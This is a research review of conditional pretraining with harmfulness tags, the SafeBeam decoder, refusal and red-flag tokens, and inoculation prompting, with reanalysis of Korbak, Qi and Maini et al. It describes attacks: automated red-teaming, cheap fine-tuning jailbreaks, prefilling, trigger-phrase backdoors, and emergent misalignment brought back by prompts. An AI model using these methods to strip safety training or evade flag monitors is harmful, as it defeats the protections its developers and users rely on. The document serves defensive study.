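In the personal-information test, the best prompts against the conditional model were lists of invented email addresses, and the model presumably continued the list. Scrubadub counts each new address as personal information even though an invented address exposes nobody, so the score overstates the harm. The failure still looks real, however. In training, sentences with a good token contained no addresses that the detector could find. The model had therefore hardly ever seen a good token followed by a list of addresses, and its training did not settle whether it should follow the token or the list. The decoder also blocked the bad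 token, so the model could not mark a new sentence as bad. If this explanation is right, an attacker can weaken the effect of a good token by putting bad text after it.

For toxicity, the three most effective prompts against the conditional model were all unfinished insults, while the three most effective against the standard model were complete abusive exclamations. There are only three examples for each model, and InstructGPT was asked for incomplete sentences anyway. Still, the difference fits the expectation that a good token has little influence over a sentence that has already turned bad.

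Bayes' rule predicts that stronger prompts shrink a labelled model's proportional advantage but leave the odds ratio about the same, and the toxicity scores allow a rough check of this. If average scores stand in for shares of toxic replies, the proportional advantage fell as expected, from 13-fold without a prompt to sixfold with the prompt that worked best against each model. But the odds ratio rose from 13 to about 126. Either the conditional model resisted strong prompts better than Bayes' rule predicts, or the search never found the prompts that would have raised its toxicity most. The second explanation is quite plausible because the search selected only weakly for toxicity. The labelled models also lost their advantage on the best prompt in exactly the two tasks where the search was highly selective against every model. This may be relevant, but the problems with the detectors prevent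 a firm conclusion.

### Why unlikelihood training succeeded on one task and failed on another

Unlikelihood training produced by far the most robust model on toxicity and the least robust on personal information. The near-random search cannot fully explain the toxicity result. Korbak and colleagues also tested the models without search, on a fixed set of challenging prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, and the unlikelihood model was again unusually robust.

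They do not explain the split. One conjecture is that the same model was hard to steer towards abuse because it made poor use of context. Its accuracy was very low on LAMBADA, which tests how well a model uses a passage to predict its last word. A hostile prompt relies on the same ability, since it needs the model to continue in the spirit of what it has read. A model weak in that ability would be hard to steer towards abuse or anything else. On personal information, the unlikelihood model matched the standard model's accuracy on LAMBADA and was about as easy to attack.

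The thresholds may explain why the damage was limited to one task. On toxicity, unlikelihood training penalised every sentence with a toxicity probability above 0.00078. That threshold is slightly more lenient than the one that left only about 5% of sentences with a good token, so the penalty probably still applied to most of the training text, including the ordinary words in it. On personal information, the penalty applied only to sentences in which Scrubadub found some. The penalty had the same weight on both tasks, so weight cannot explain the difference.

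Vocabulary may have contributed too. Slurs and insults occur almost only in sentences that the detector flags, so training lowers their probability nearly every time they appear. Personal information consists of digits, common names and fragments of web addresses, which also occur in many harmless sentences, where training raises their probability again.

Some evidence counts against the conjecture that the unlikelihood model's robustness on toxicity is largely a side effect of lost ability. Its word choice was about as varied as the standard model's, and its text was only slightly more repetitive. After fine-tuning on language-understanding tasks, it averaged 68.8, compared with 72.1 for the standard model, so it had not collapsed. A direct test would give it harmless prompts and measure how well its replies stay on topic. Replies that drift off topic would support the conjecture.

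### Labels throughout training against labels added late

Korbak and colleagues tested timing by adding feedback only for the last 50% or 10% of training. On all three tasks, neither late start reached the score of conditional training from the beginning, and the gap was wider for the later start. For personal information they give exact figures:

| When conditional training began | Tokens with labels | Misalignment score | Relative to labels throughout |
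|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 3.32 billion | 0.0013 | 1 |
| At 50% | 1.66 billion | 0.0018 | 1.4 |
| At 90% | about 330 million | 0.0023 | 1.8 |

Korbak and colleagues describe early labels on this task as "two to three times more effective" than labels in the last stretch of training, but the ratio of the scores is only 1.8. "Effective" could instead refer to how far each method lowered the standard model's score, in which case the claim would hold if that model scored between 0.0028 and 0.0033. They plot its score but do not state it. They also attribute the 0.0023 to fine-tuning on 3.3 billion tokens, which is the whole training budget; the correct figure is about 330 million. Korbak's doctoral thesis, *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024), repeats both the claim and the wrong token count.

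The difference was larger under attack. On personal information, it took ten rounds (200 prompts) to push the early-labelled model to the score that a late-labelled model reached after one round (20 prompts). That is a real gain, but a small obstacle to anyone who can generate prompts automatically. Under attack, labelling throughout training always beat labelling just the last 10%, but it only tended to beat labelling the last 50%. The advantage was clear on toxicity and personal information, but not on Python style.

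It is hard to tell how much of this is due to timing, because the late starters also received fewer labels and had to learn two new tokens in the middle of training. Korbak and colleagues report a notable drop in both avoidance and ability over the first 100 million tokens after the new tokens were added, even though they had chosen starting values meant to limit the disruption. For the model with 330 million tokens left, recovery would have taken up nearly a third of the remaining training. If only 5% of sentences carried a good token in the toxicity task, that model also saw perhaps 16 million tokens of good-labelled text, which is very little for learning a new way of writing.

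Korbak and colleagues conclude that alignment is "closely tied to the quantity of human feedback" in training, which agrees with the theory that a model retains what it has learned from more data. Elsewhere they attribute the gap to the order of training, arguing that it is easier to learn good behaviour from the start than to learn bad behaviour and then unlearn it. Comparing the early-labelled model halfway through training with the late-labelled model at the end would distinguish the two explanations, since both have then seen 1.66 billion labelled tokens. They plot both curves but do not make this comparison in their text.

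The models that received feedback only late in training are also a poor stand-in for post-trained chat models. For the late stage, Korbak and colleagues tried reinforcement learning with a penalty for drifting from the original model, a standard way to train assistants, but dropped it because it performed less well than their supervised methods. The experiments therefore compare early and late use of the same supervised methods. They do not show that labels in pretraining beat well-executed reinforcement learning, and the researchers thought labels unlikely to match its data efficiency when the goal is a deployable assistant. Korbak treats feedback in pretraining as a first layer, with fine-tuning, prompting and reinforcement learning added on top. On that view, early labels should make the later stages work better, but his experiments do not test this because they end before any later stage.

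### Later fine-tuning tested ability, not avoidance

Korbak and colleagues fine-tuned their models on eight tasks from GLUE, a standard test of language understanding that includes judging the sentiment of a sentence and deciding whether one sentence follows from another. The conditional models scored about the same as the standard ones, with 71.4 against 72.1 for those trained on the toxicity task and 72.5 against 72.1 for those trained on personal information. A randomly initialised model scored 53.4. The labels therefore did little harm to what the models learned about language.

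The GLUE results don't show whether avoidance survived fine-tuning. For each task, the researchers added a new output layer that chose between categories or gave a rating, so the model wrote no text for a detector to score. But this was genuine benign fine-tuning, so sampling text from the same models afterwards, through their original output layer, would have been an easy first test of durability.

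Another experiment by Korbak and colleagues came closer to testing whether the avoidance survives later fine-tuning. They trained a model conditionally for the first 1.6 billion tokens, then switched to standard training on text without labels, and compared it with a model trained in the opposite order. The second half of the first model's training amounts to further training many times longer than ordinary fine-tuning, on web text with its usual share of abuse. The paper plots misalignment scores over training, but neither it nor the later thesis draws a conclusion from these curves. Even a clear rise in the score after the switch could have two explanations. The model might have lost the avoidance, or it might have kept the link between token and text but learned that text usually comes without tokens. Sampling both with and without the good token would distinguish the two.

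### What the attacker could not do

The attack covered a narrow part of what a real attacker might try, because InstructGPT supplied only the prompt and could not remove the good token or unblock the bad one. When the researchers ran their models with the bad token instead, the models tended to write toxic text, though not always, since much of the training text that followed that token was harmless. The robustness figures therefore apply to a model used through an interface whose operator controls the tokens.

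The test was also limited because the detector that had labelled the training data guided the search. A prompt that drew abuse in slang the detector misses would have stayed in the pool with a low score and rarely served as an example for new prompts. The test therefore could not detect the only kind of bad text that a perfectly trained model would still produce, the kind the detector had labelled good. Scoring the same responses with an independent classifier or human readers would at least have shown how much abuse went uncounted.

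The models were base models that continued whatever text they received and did not refuse anything. The measured harms were rudeness, names and addresses, and untidy code. Resisting a prompt that draws out an insult is related to resisting a jailbreak that extracts dangerous instructions, but resisting the jailbreak requires a model that can understand such a request and has a reason to decline it.

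### Whether the results extend to larger models

When a reader asked how the results would change in models with billions of parameters, the researchers said they were not sure. They suggested that the steady improvement with more training data might be weak evidence that larger models would improve too. They also cited findings that larger models forget less of their training data. This would make bad behaviour harder to remove late in training, which would favour using labels early. But they doubted that this pattern holds when later training deliberately pushes the model to forget, as safety training does. Newer work on conditional pretraining, including *Steerable by Design* (2026), continues this research.

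Google tried control tokens for toxicity in PaLM 2, a commercial model released in 2023. Korbak says Google got good results by adding the tokens to only a fraction of the pretraining data. If so, developers may not need to label everything, which would make labelling cheaper and count against the idea that the volume of labels is decisive. But the evidence is thin. *Dolma* (2024), which documents an open training corpus and reviews how other developers prepared theirs, notes that Google identified toxic text with Perspective API, a public toxicity classifier, but did not give the threshold or the length of text it scored. It adds that Google described the control tokens in too little detail for others to reproduce the method. Neither account gives a figure for the reduction in toxicity, compares the tokens with safety measures added after pretraining, or mentions an attack on them.

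## How avoidance added after pretraining holds up

The case for using labels in pretraining rests on the claim that the avoidance they teach will outlast any that developers can add later. Ordinary safety training is easy to outlast, because fine-tuning on a handful of harmful examples can undo it. But developers can protect safety training during fine-tuning, and they can also teach labels in post-training, so an unprotected chat model is too weak a comparison.

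### What fine-tuning does to ordinary safety training

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat, two chat models that had already received extensive safety training. They gave each model 330 harmful instructions before and after fine-tuning, and had GPT-4 score the replies from 1 to 5. The table shows the share of replies that got the worst score.

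| Fine-tuning data | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama-2-7B-Chat |
|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful examples | 1.8% → 88.8% | 0.3% → 50.0% |
| 100 harmful examples | 1.8% → 91.8% | 0.3% → 80.0% |
| Alpaca (harmless instructions and answers) | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Dolly (harmless instructions and answers) | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |

The starting rates differ because each dataset came with its own system prompt, a standing instruction placed before the conversation. Training on ten harmful examples cost less than $0.20 through OpenAI's service and took five updates of the weights on Llama. Another ten examples, which contained nothing harmful and only trained the models to obey, raised the rates from zero to as much as 87.3% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 72.1% for Llama, so a provider can't rely on screening customers' data for harmful content.

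Those models are now old, but later ones had the same problem. Li, Wang and Li (2025), in *Fine-tuning Jailbreaks under Highly Constrained Black-box Settings*, report attack success rates above 97% for GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o after fine-tuning through OpenAI's platform. They allowed five attempts per request, so their measure favours the attacker more than the 2023 ones did. Newer models have since overtaken both, and this result does not show how they would fare.

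How much fine-tuning on harmless data weakens refusals depends heavily on the data. Alpaca consists of general instructions followed by compliant answers, so it trains a model to do whatever it is asked. School arithmetic, the usual benign test for labelled models, probably weakens refusals less. *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, an anonymous conference submission, reports a more extreme case, in which fine-tuning Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmless Alpaca examples, all asking for lists, raised its harmfulness score from 0% to 56%. A hundred openly harmful examples raised it to 75%. The list examples closely resembled one another, and the researchers suggest that the model overfitted to them and so lost its earlier training.

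The same study also varied the original safety data. The researchers trained a chat model from the Llama-2-7B base, using either the safety examples most similar to the later fine-tuning data or the least similar ones. After fine-tuning, the model was up to 10.33 percentage points more harmful with the similar examples than with the dissimilar ones. How long safety training lasts therefore depends partly on the data that follows it. A model that learned avoidance from labelled text may keep it after fine-tuning on arithmetic but lose it after fine-tuning on lists, so the comparison with post-training should cover both.

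### Protecting safety training during fine-tuning

The simplest protection is replay, which mixes safe examples into the fine-tuning data. Qi and colleagues tested this on GPT-3.5 Turbo, using harmful requests answered with refusals as the safe examples. After fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples alone, 91.8% of the model's replies received the worst score for harmfulness. Adding 10 safe examples reduced this to 72.1%, adding 50 to 26.4%, and adding 100 to 23.0%. When the fine-tuning data was Alpaca, 500 safe examples reduced the rate from 31.8% to 19.7%, and 1,000 did not reduce it further.

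Replay therefore helps a great deal, but it doesn't restore the original model's rate of 1.8% in the test with harmful examples. Qi and colleagues think this is because the original model was trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, while the added examples supplied only supervised training. The examples also came from a public dataset. OpenAI could have replayed its own safety data, so these figures may understate what a provider can achieve.

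Another approach constrains what fine-tuning can change. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Few Tokens, Big Leverage*, begin by finding the tokens on which refusals depend. They compare a safety-trained model with its base model on harmful prompts $x$, and give each token $v$ in the vocabulary the score

$$d(v)=\mathbb{E}_{x,t}\big[p_{\text{safe}}(v\mid x,y_{<t})-p_{\text{base}}(v\mid x,y_{<t})\big],$$

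where $y_{<t}$ is the safe reply up to position $t$, and $\mathbb{E}$ averages over prompts and positions. Tokens with high scores are those that safety training made more likely. For Qwen2.5-7B, the top ten include "I", "cannot", "provide", "but" and a comma.

During fine-tuning, their method, PACT, adds a penalty whenever the model's probabilities for these tokens drift from those of the original safety-trained model. The probabilities of other tokens can change almost freely, so the model can still learn its new task. However, the original model also becomes less likely to refuse when a harmful training answer is in its context, which makes it a weaker reference. PACT therefore also runs the original model with the user's request hidden and blends the two sets of predictions.

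Wang and colleagues tested PACT on models with 1 to 9 billion parameters, using three harmless tasks with up to 10% harmful data mixed in. They report attack success rates of 5.75% to 9.27% on StrongREJECT and 13.5% to 29.5% on HarmBench, two sets of harmful requests. They also report about the same task accuracy as ordinary fine-tuning. The attack success rates are much lower than with unprotected safety training, though nearly 30% is still high for a defended model.

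It is less clear that safety depends on so few tokens. When Wang and colleagues raised the scores of the top 50 tokens at every step, attack success on Qwen2.5-7B fell from 33.5% to 0.5%. Blocking the same tokens raised attack success only to 41.5%, and the increase should have been larger if the model's safety depended mostly on them. But a model that cannot write "I" or a comma may produce broken text that a judge counts as harmless, which would hide some of the effect.

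Like replay, PACT protects a model only where the provider controls the fine-tuning.

### Refusal tokens

Labels themselves can also wait until post-training. Jain, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal Tokens*, put a special token before every reply in the fine-tuning data, either "refuse" or "respond". The model learns to choose one of the two before it writes anything else. In use, the operator sets a threshold $T$ and makes the model begin with the refuse token whenever

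$$p(\text{refuse}\mid\text{request})>T.$$

Lowering $T$ makes the model refuse more often without further training.

The researchers trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 base model on ordinary conversations, about 10,000 refusals, and about 1,000 harmless requests that resemble ones it should refuse. The tokens improved the F1 score, which combines missed refusals with unnecessary ones, from 0.918 to 0.940. They raised refusals of unsafe requests only from 99.2% to 99.5%. Most of the improvement was on other requests, such as incomplete questions and questions about the model's feelings. Setting $T$ to 0.1 raised refusals of unsafe requests to 100%, but it also raised refusals of the harmless lookalikes from 13.3% to 22.8%.

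The model usually refused after producing the refuse token, but a judge counted 29 of 1,048 such replies as answers. Many of these were disclaimers followed by reasonable information, so they were not all failures. The tokens also made the model more consistent across five attempts at each request. It made the same choice every time on 87% of requests, compared with 81% without the tokens. That should help a little against attackers who repeat a request, although the test included harmless requests and nobody was trying to break the model.

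Jain and colleagues report no results for jailbreaks or later fine-tuning. They acknowledge that a user who could insert the respond token could bypass the method, and they rely on the provider to prevent this. The good token in conditional training depends on the operator in the same way. With a refusal token, the model also chooses whether to refuse at the start of the reply, where ordinary safety training is already concentrated, so there is little reason to expect the method to last longer than that training.

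### Red-flag tokens

Xhonneux, Dobre and colleagues (2025), in *A generative approach to LLM harmfulness detection with special red flag tokens*, let the label appear anywhere in a reply. They train a chat model to produce a red-flag token when its reply is harmful or about to become so. This is the closest post-training relative of the harmfulness tag, which also appears at random positions inside harmful text. The loss has three parts:

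$$\mathcal{L}=\alpha_{\text{CE}}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{flag}}+\alpha_{\text{rf}}\,\mathcal{D}_{\text{after flag}}+\alpha_{\text{benign}}\,\mathcal{D}_{\text{benign}} .$$

Suppose a harmful reply has 100 tokens and the researchers insert the flag after the twelfth. The first part raises the flag's probability at every position up to that one, sometimes leaving out the first few. The second keeps the model's predictions after the flag close to the original model's, and the third does the same for harmless conversations. The $\alpha$ terms set the relative weights of the three parts.

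This training does not make the model avoid harmful text, which it still produces as before. The protection comes from the service, which checks the flag's probability at each step and withholds the reply if that probability passes a threshold. Xhonneux and colleagues therefore do not recommend the method when the attacker has the weights, because a flagged answer is just as useful to that attacker as an unflagged one.

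The tests used 159 harmful requests and three chat models, which were versions of Llama 3.2, Mistral and Phi-3.5. An attack counted as failed if the model refused or if the flag's probability exceeded 0.1% for Llama and Phi, or 1% for Mistral.

| Attack | Result |
|---|---|
| Prefilling | Nearly always caught, on all three models |
| Up to 16 attempts per request | Nearly always caught, on all three models |
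| Removing the model's internal refusal signal (needs the weights) | Failed on Llama, succeeded on Mistral and Phi |
| Optimising the input as numbers instead of words (needs the weights) | Succeeded on Mistral; hard to interpret on Llama |

The prefilling result is encouraging because a compliant opening usually defeats ordinary safety training. But the service could also check the flag on the attacker's opening words, so some of the protection came from detection before the model had written anything. An ordinary chat model in the same test could rely only on its refusals. The researchers skipped GCG attacks because these had failed to break the original Llama model.

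For the fine-tuning test, the researchers stored what the model had learned about flags as a separate module of small weight changes. They fine-tuned Llama on about 100 harmful examples and then added the module again, sometimes more than once. This recovered much of the model's ability to detect harm. The result shows that a provider who keeps the module can restore much of the ability, not that the ability survives fine-tuning. A module from adversarial training, which trains a model against simulated attacks, also restored a good deal of safety, so the benefit is not specific to labels.

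The most informative comparison is with a version of the flag that always came first in the reply. The two versions did almost equally well against attacks on the input. After harmful fine-tuning, the version that always came first had a much worse trade-off between catching harmful replies and raising false alarms, and adding its module again did not help. This fits the view that fine-tuning does most of its damage at the start of a reply. It also suggests that a harmfulness tag's durability could come partly from its position in the text, whether or not the model learned the tag in pretraining.

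### Inoculation prompting

Refusal and red-flag tokens mark the model's own replies. Inoculation prompting adds an instruction requesting the bad behaviour to bad training examples. When developers later use the model without that instruction, the behaviour appears much less often. The method closely resembles conditional training, but it is applied during fine-tuning and uses a plain-language instruction in place of the bad token.

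Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) demonstrated the technique in *Inoculation Prompting*, using mathematics answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. GPT-4.1 fine-tuned on these answers learned to use both Spanish and capitals. When the researchers added "You always speak in Spanish" to the training examples and removed it after training, the model replied in English but still often used capitals.

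Their explanation is that the instruction makes the unwanted trait less surprising. Training pushes hardest on tokens to which the model assigns low probability, so an instruction that already makes Spanish likely greatly reduces the pressure to change the model's general behavior.

The more serious test was emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on one narrow kind of bad example, such as insecure code, makes a model behave badly on unrelated subjects. Inoculating the models by adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training examples nearly eliminated this on three datasets. But the models still learned the narrow behaviour and showed it without the instruction. They still wrote insecure code, perhaps because the instruction described malice rather than bad code. Inoculation therefore limited how far the bad behaviour spread, which is a weaker result than teaching the model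 to avoid it.

The protection also depended on the instruction's wording. An instruction about writing code that did not mention the fault had no protective effect, and neither did a meaningless string of characters. A label has to mean something to the model before the model can link the bad behaviour to that label instead of learning it in general.

### How the suppressed behaviour returns

Tan and colleagues found that other system prompts could bring the behaviour back fairly easily. Even the prompt "You write secure code" brought out broad misalignment in a model inoculated against the effects of insecure code.

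*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) studied the problem more systematically in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. Inoculation prevented misalignment on standard questions, but the inoculation prompt brought it back, as did harmless prompts of a similar form and prompts with the opposite meaning. This effect weakened but did not disappear when the training examples came from the model itself or included written reasoning. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) offers a partial explanation. Prompts recover more of the behaviour when they put the model in an internal state closer to the one the inoculation prompt produces.

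Mixing good data with bad, as replay does, has the same problem. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned models on insecure code mixed with helpful, harmless conversations. On standard questions, misaligned answers stayed below 0.4% for GPT-4o and 2.1% for GPT-4.1, even when 90% of the data was insecure code. When the models were asked to answer in the form of a Python string, the rates were 22.3% and 31.2% with only 20% insecure code. Training on up to 10,000 good conversations after the insecure code also left misalignment that code-like prompts could bring out.

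A replay defence that looks successful on plain requests may therefore have hidden some of the damage. Qi and colleagues deliberately produced this effect in 2023 by fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on harmful examples containing a trigger phrase and safe examples without it. The model gave the worst kind of reply to 4.2% of plain harmful requests and to 63.3% of harmful requests that included the phrase.

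The interventions still have some value, since Dubiński and colleagues note that they also reduce misbehaviour when a trigger is present. But the results suggest that labels in pretraining may have the same weakness, because they too tie bad text to a context instead of removing it. Korbak and colleagues' red-teaming searched for prompts that produced bad text, but did not specifically test contexts resembling the bad token's.

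### Giving a label its meaning before post-training

Outside the work on harmfulness tags and safety verdicts, hardly any of these studies has a matched model that saw the same labels in pretraining. Without one, a study can show how well a post-training method holds up, but not whether starting earlier would have helped. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (O'Brien, Young and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing that, and it uses a much larger model than the experiments with pretraining labels.

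The researchers replaced the inoculation prompt with a new token that would never appear in ordinary use. Since a new token means nothing at first, they taught the model its meaning in midtraining. They trained the base version of Nemotron 3 Super, a 120-billion-parameter model from Nvidia, on about 300 million tokens of invented documents, mixed with an equal amount of ordinary pretraining text. The documents described AI systems that behaved badly in a "quarantine" mode, marked by the new token, and well everywhere else. The researchers then taught the model to hold conversations and fine-tuned it on 18,447 examples of risky medical, financial and sporting advice, with the token in the system prompt. Finally, they tested the model without the token.

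The model gave risky advice 21% of the time, compared with 49% for a model fine-tuned with the same system prompts but no special midtraining. Its misalignment rate on other subjects was 17%, compared with 41% for the other model. It also kept harmless habits from the same examples, such as answering in German. Because both models saw the same bad advice, most of the difference should come from what the first model learned about the token during midtraining.

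However, ordinary inoculation prompting did better without any special midtraining. It produced less risky advice, about the same amount of misalignment elsewhere, and better transfer of the harmless habits. This counts against the idea that an earlier label is automatically better. But the prompt also relies on pretraining, because the model had learned words such as "harmful" and "dangerous" from far more text than the 300 million tokens that defined the new label. The difference may therefore be due more to how much training each label had than to when that training took place.

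The new token did not fully contain the misalignment either. Even without the token, prompts that resembled those in the risky-advice training brought some of it back, presumably because the model had also learned to associate the bad advice with the words around it. The benefit also depended on the training setup, and O'Brien and colleagues could not reproduce it reliably in the 30-billion- and 550-billion-parameter models of the same family.

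## Harmfulness tags in a 1.7-billion-parameter model, before and after benign fine-tuning

Two studies led from Carnegie Mellon University compare labels in pretraining with labels added later. Their models have 1.7 billion parameters, about fourteen times as many as those Korbak and colleagues red-teamed. Maini and colleagues trained the SafeLM models on harmfulness tags and several kinds of rewritten text, then measured how much safety survived fine-tuning on school mathematics. Sam and colleagues, a smaller group from the same team, varied when in pretraining these changes began. Models with the full recipe remained far safer after fine-tuning than models with standard pretraining. But about half of this advantage came from the SafeBeam decoder, and neither study establishes that the tags help without it.

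### Scoring, rewriting and tagging the text

SafeLM's training data contained 600 billion tokens of educational web pages, programming questions, mathematics and synthetic text. Maini and colleagues gave web text a safety score from 0 to 5. A score of 0 means nothing unsafe, 1 covers mild profanity, 3 covers stereotypes and moderate violence, and 5 covers hate speech and instructions for illegal acts. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, scored a sample. Two cheaper models then scored the full corpus: a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that followed the same rubric, and a small classifier trained on the sample.

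The researchers kept the higher of the two scores, which catches more harmful text but also marks more harmless text as unsafe. Some models they rejected as scorers rated harmless text far too harshly. One gave an article about motorised sunglasses a 4 for "suggestion of self-harm and potential radiation exposure". The chosen pair still tended to overrate harmless text. Overrating is the safer error for a label, because a perfectly trained model produces bad text only where the scorer missed it. But the tag probably also partly marks sensitive subjects, especially since the rubric gives 2 points to mild medical advice without a disclaimer.

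The researchers also used the scores to choose how to rewrite the text. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model turned text scoring 1 to 3 into lessons, podcasts and conversations that kept the facts and explained why the subject was sensitive. For example, a web page showing a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth became a conversation between a parent and a child. This produced over 100 billion tokens. Text scoring 4 or 5 became dialogues in which a user asks for something harmful and an assistant declines and explains why. The researchers then turned those dialogues into articles on ethics, which they call moral education.

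A program inserts the tag into the original unsafe text with a 5% probability before each word except the first. The researchers also tried 3% and 10%, but 5% gave the lowest attack success rate.

### SafeBeam step by step

Ordinary beam search keeps several partial replies, called beams, and extends them all in parallel. SafeBeam adds a filter to each step:

1. For each of the $k$ beams, take the $N$ most likely next tokens and form the extended texts.
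2. For each extended text, compute the probability that the token after it would be a harmfulness tag.
3. Drop the half of the candidates with the highest tag probabilities.
4. Keep the $k$ most probable of the remaining candidates as the new beams.

When the reply is complete, the decoder returns the most probable beam. Suppose the text so far is "The bus was late again. The driver is a", with $k=2$ and $N=6$. The numbers below are invented.

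| Next word | Probability | Tag probability after it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| worthless | 0.30 | 4.0% | Dropped by the filter |
| complete | 0.20 | 2.1% | Dropped by the filter |
| man | 0.12 | 0.3% | Kept |
| lazy | 0.10 | 3.2% | Dropped by the filter |
| woman | 0.06 | 0.2% | Kept |
| friend | 0.05 | 0.1% | Passes the filter, but is less probable |

Ordinary beam search would have kept "worthless" and "complete". SafeBeam drops both before the model has written "idiot", and it drops "complete" even though the sentence could have ended in "complete professional".

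The filter always removes half of the candidates, however high or low their tag probabilities are. If every continuation of a prompt is harmful, half of them still pass, and SafeBeam picks from those with lower tag probabilities. The filter also removes half when all the continuations are harmless, based on meaningless differences, and this could discard the best wording.

A relative filter does have one advantage over a fixed threshold. In a well-fitted model, the probability of a tag after text $y$ should be roughly

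$$\pi_\theta(\text{tag}\mid y)\approx 0.05\times P(\text{unsafe}\mid y).$$

But a reply with no tags looks more like safe text the longer it gets, because in training, 100 words of unsafe text have only a $0.95^{100}$, or about 0.6%, chance of containing no tag. If the words alone would make the text 99% likely to be unsafe, 100 words without a tag reduce that to about 37%, and the tag probability falls from nearly 5% to under 2%. Someone monitoring the reply with a fixed threshold could miss the harm. SafeBeam would be less affected, because all the candidates at a given step are the same length, so the missing tags lower their tag probabilities without changing their order. Real models may not pick up on missing tags this precisely, and neither study measures whether they do.

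### Attack success at three stages

Maini and colleagues tested each model after pretraining, after post-training and after benign fine-tuning. For the first test, they rewrote harmful requests as openings for the base models to complete. They post-trained the models on ordinary conversations with about 10% refusal data, then tested them on four public sets of harmful requests. After fine-tuning the models on GSM8K, they ran the same test again. They used an automatic judge from HarmBench to classify replies as harmful or harmless.

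| Stage | Standard pretraining | Safety pretraining, ordinary decoding | Safety pretraining, SafeBeam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 44.1% | 28.8% | 11.6% |
| After safety training | 1.6% | 0.7% | 0.0% |
| After fine-tuning on GSM8K | 38.8% | 23.0% | 8.3% |

Maini and colleagues summarise the first row as 44% against 11%, and the last as a fall from 38.8% to about 8% (8.4% in the published abstract). Both summaries compare a standard model under ordinary decoding with a safety-pretrained model under SafeBeam. After fine-tuning, safety pretraining accounts for 15.8 points of the difference, measured under ordinary decoding, and switching to SafeBeam accounts for the other 14.7.

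After safety training, the three columns are nearly the same, so a developer who tested only at that stage would see no reason to change the pretraining data. Fine-tuning on arithmetic then separates them again. Maini and colleagues report "only a marginal increase" for the safety-pretrained models, but that describes the 8.3% figure at most. Under ordinary decoding, the rate rose from 0.7% to 23.0%.

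After fine-tuning, the three rates are 88%, 80% and 72% of those for the matching base models. This is roughly what elasticity predicts, with each model drifting back towards the behaviour it learned in pretraining, which was safer in the safety-pretrained models. But the comparison is loose, because the base models completed rewritten openings while the fine-tuned models answered requests.

The table also contains the best evidence that the tag itself is durable. SafeBeam lowered the rate by 60% in the base model, from 28.8% to 11.6%, and by 64% after fine-tuning, from 23.0% to 8.3%. If fine-tuning had erased the model's association between the tag and harmful text, the second reduction should have been much smaller. This fits the prediction that fine-tuning on untagged arithmetic would do little to weaken that association. Post-training may also have helped, since it included some tagged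 examples for the tagged models, which would have reinforced the association.

Fine-tuning on harmful data would be a much harder test. Harmful answers without tags would directly train the model to leave such text untagged, and SafeBeam would then have less to filter on. Neither study tried this, and the three-stage test used no jailbreaks. Li and colleagues later tested SafeLM against stronger attacks.

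The standard model was also a weak baseline. One round of fine-tuning on school arithmetic raised its rate from 1.6% to 38.8%. That is more than twice the rate that the much broader Alpaca data produced in Llama-2-7B-Chat, although the two tests used different requests and judges. A small model with a single light course of supervised safety training probably starts with weaker safety behaviour than a commercial chat model and loses it faster. The researchers didn't protect the standard model with replay during fine-tuning, which would have made the comparison fairer and taken little extra compute.

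### Which parts of the recipe lowered the rate

Maini and colleagues also built the recipe up in stages, fine-tuning each version on GSM8K before testing it.

| Pretraining data | Attack success rate after GSM8K |
|---|---|
| Raw data | 38.8% |
| Only text that scored 0 | 43.8% |
| Rewritten text added | 33.6% |
| Refusal dialogues added | 25.1% |
| Moral education added | 20.0% or 23.0% |
| Full recipe with tags, under SafeBeam | 8.3% |

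The fifth row has two values because the researchers' discussion gives 20.0% and their chart gives 23.0%. The chart is probably right, since the three-stage comparison also has 23.0%. Neither value supports the researchers' claim that moral education produced the largest gain. It lowered the rate by at most 5.1 points, compared with 10.2 for rewritten text and 8.5 for refusals.

Training only on the safest text made the model slightly worse than training on everything. Maini and colleagues explain that a model that has never seen unsafe text does not learn how to respond to it. That is plausible, and it supports keeping bad text in some form. But the five-point difference comes from comparing one model of each kind, with no margin of error. The result also concerns general web text, which is a different problem from removing a specific body of hazardous knowledge.

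The refusal dialogues may be limited evidence about pretraining because they have the same form as the test, a harmful request followed by a reply. Adding them effectively moves a large amount of ordinary refusal training to an earlier stage. Their success suggests that the volume or timing of refusal training matters, but it provides little evidence about labels.

The last row adds the tags, but it also brings the original harmful text back into training so that there is something to tag, puts some tagged examples into post-training, and switches the decoder. A model trained on raw data with only the tags added, and tested with and without SafeBeam, would help show what the tags contribute, but the researchers don't report one.

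The researchers also don't clearly report how the tags affect the model under ordinary decoding, and these results don't show that the tags help there. The three-stage comparison gives a rate of 23.0% for safety pretraining without SafeBeam, and the build-up chart gives the same rate for the version with moral education and no tags. Both figures may come from the same untagged model, in which case the researchers published no result for a tagged model under ordinary decoding. Or they may come from two models, one tagged and one not, in which case the tags made no difference without SafeBeam.

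The public release makes the first reading a little more likely. The model card, locuslab's *SafeLM-1.7B Instruct*, describes scoring, rephrasing and refusal training, and the name of the released file lists rephrasing, refusal and moral education. Neither mentions tags. If the name is complete, the released model was trained on the rewritten data without the tag, so SafeBeam has no tag to use. The first reading would also weaken the estimate of the tag's durability, because the 60% and 64% reductions would then reflect the tags and the decoder together. Their similarity would still be evidence that fine-tuning on arithmetic did little damage to whatever SafeBeam relies on.

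### Tags in pretraining against tags in instruction tuning

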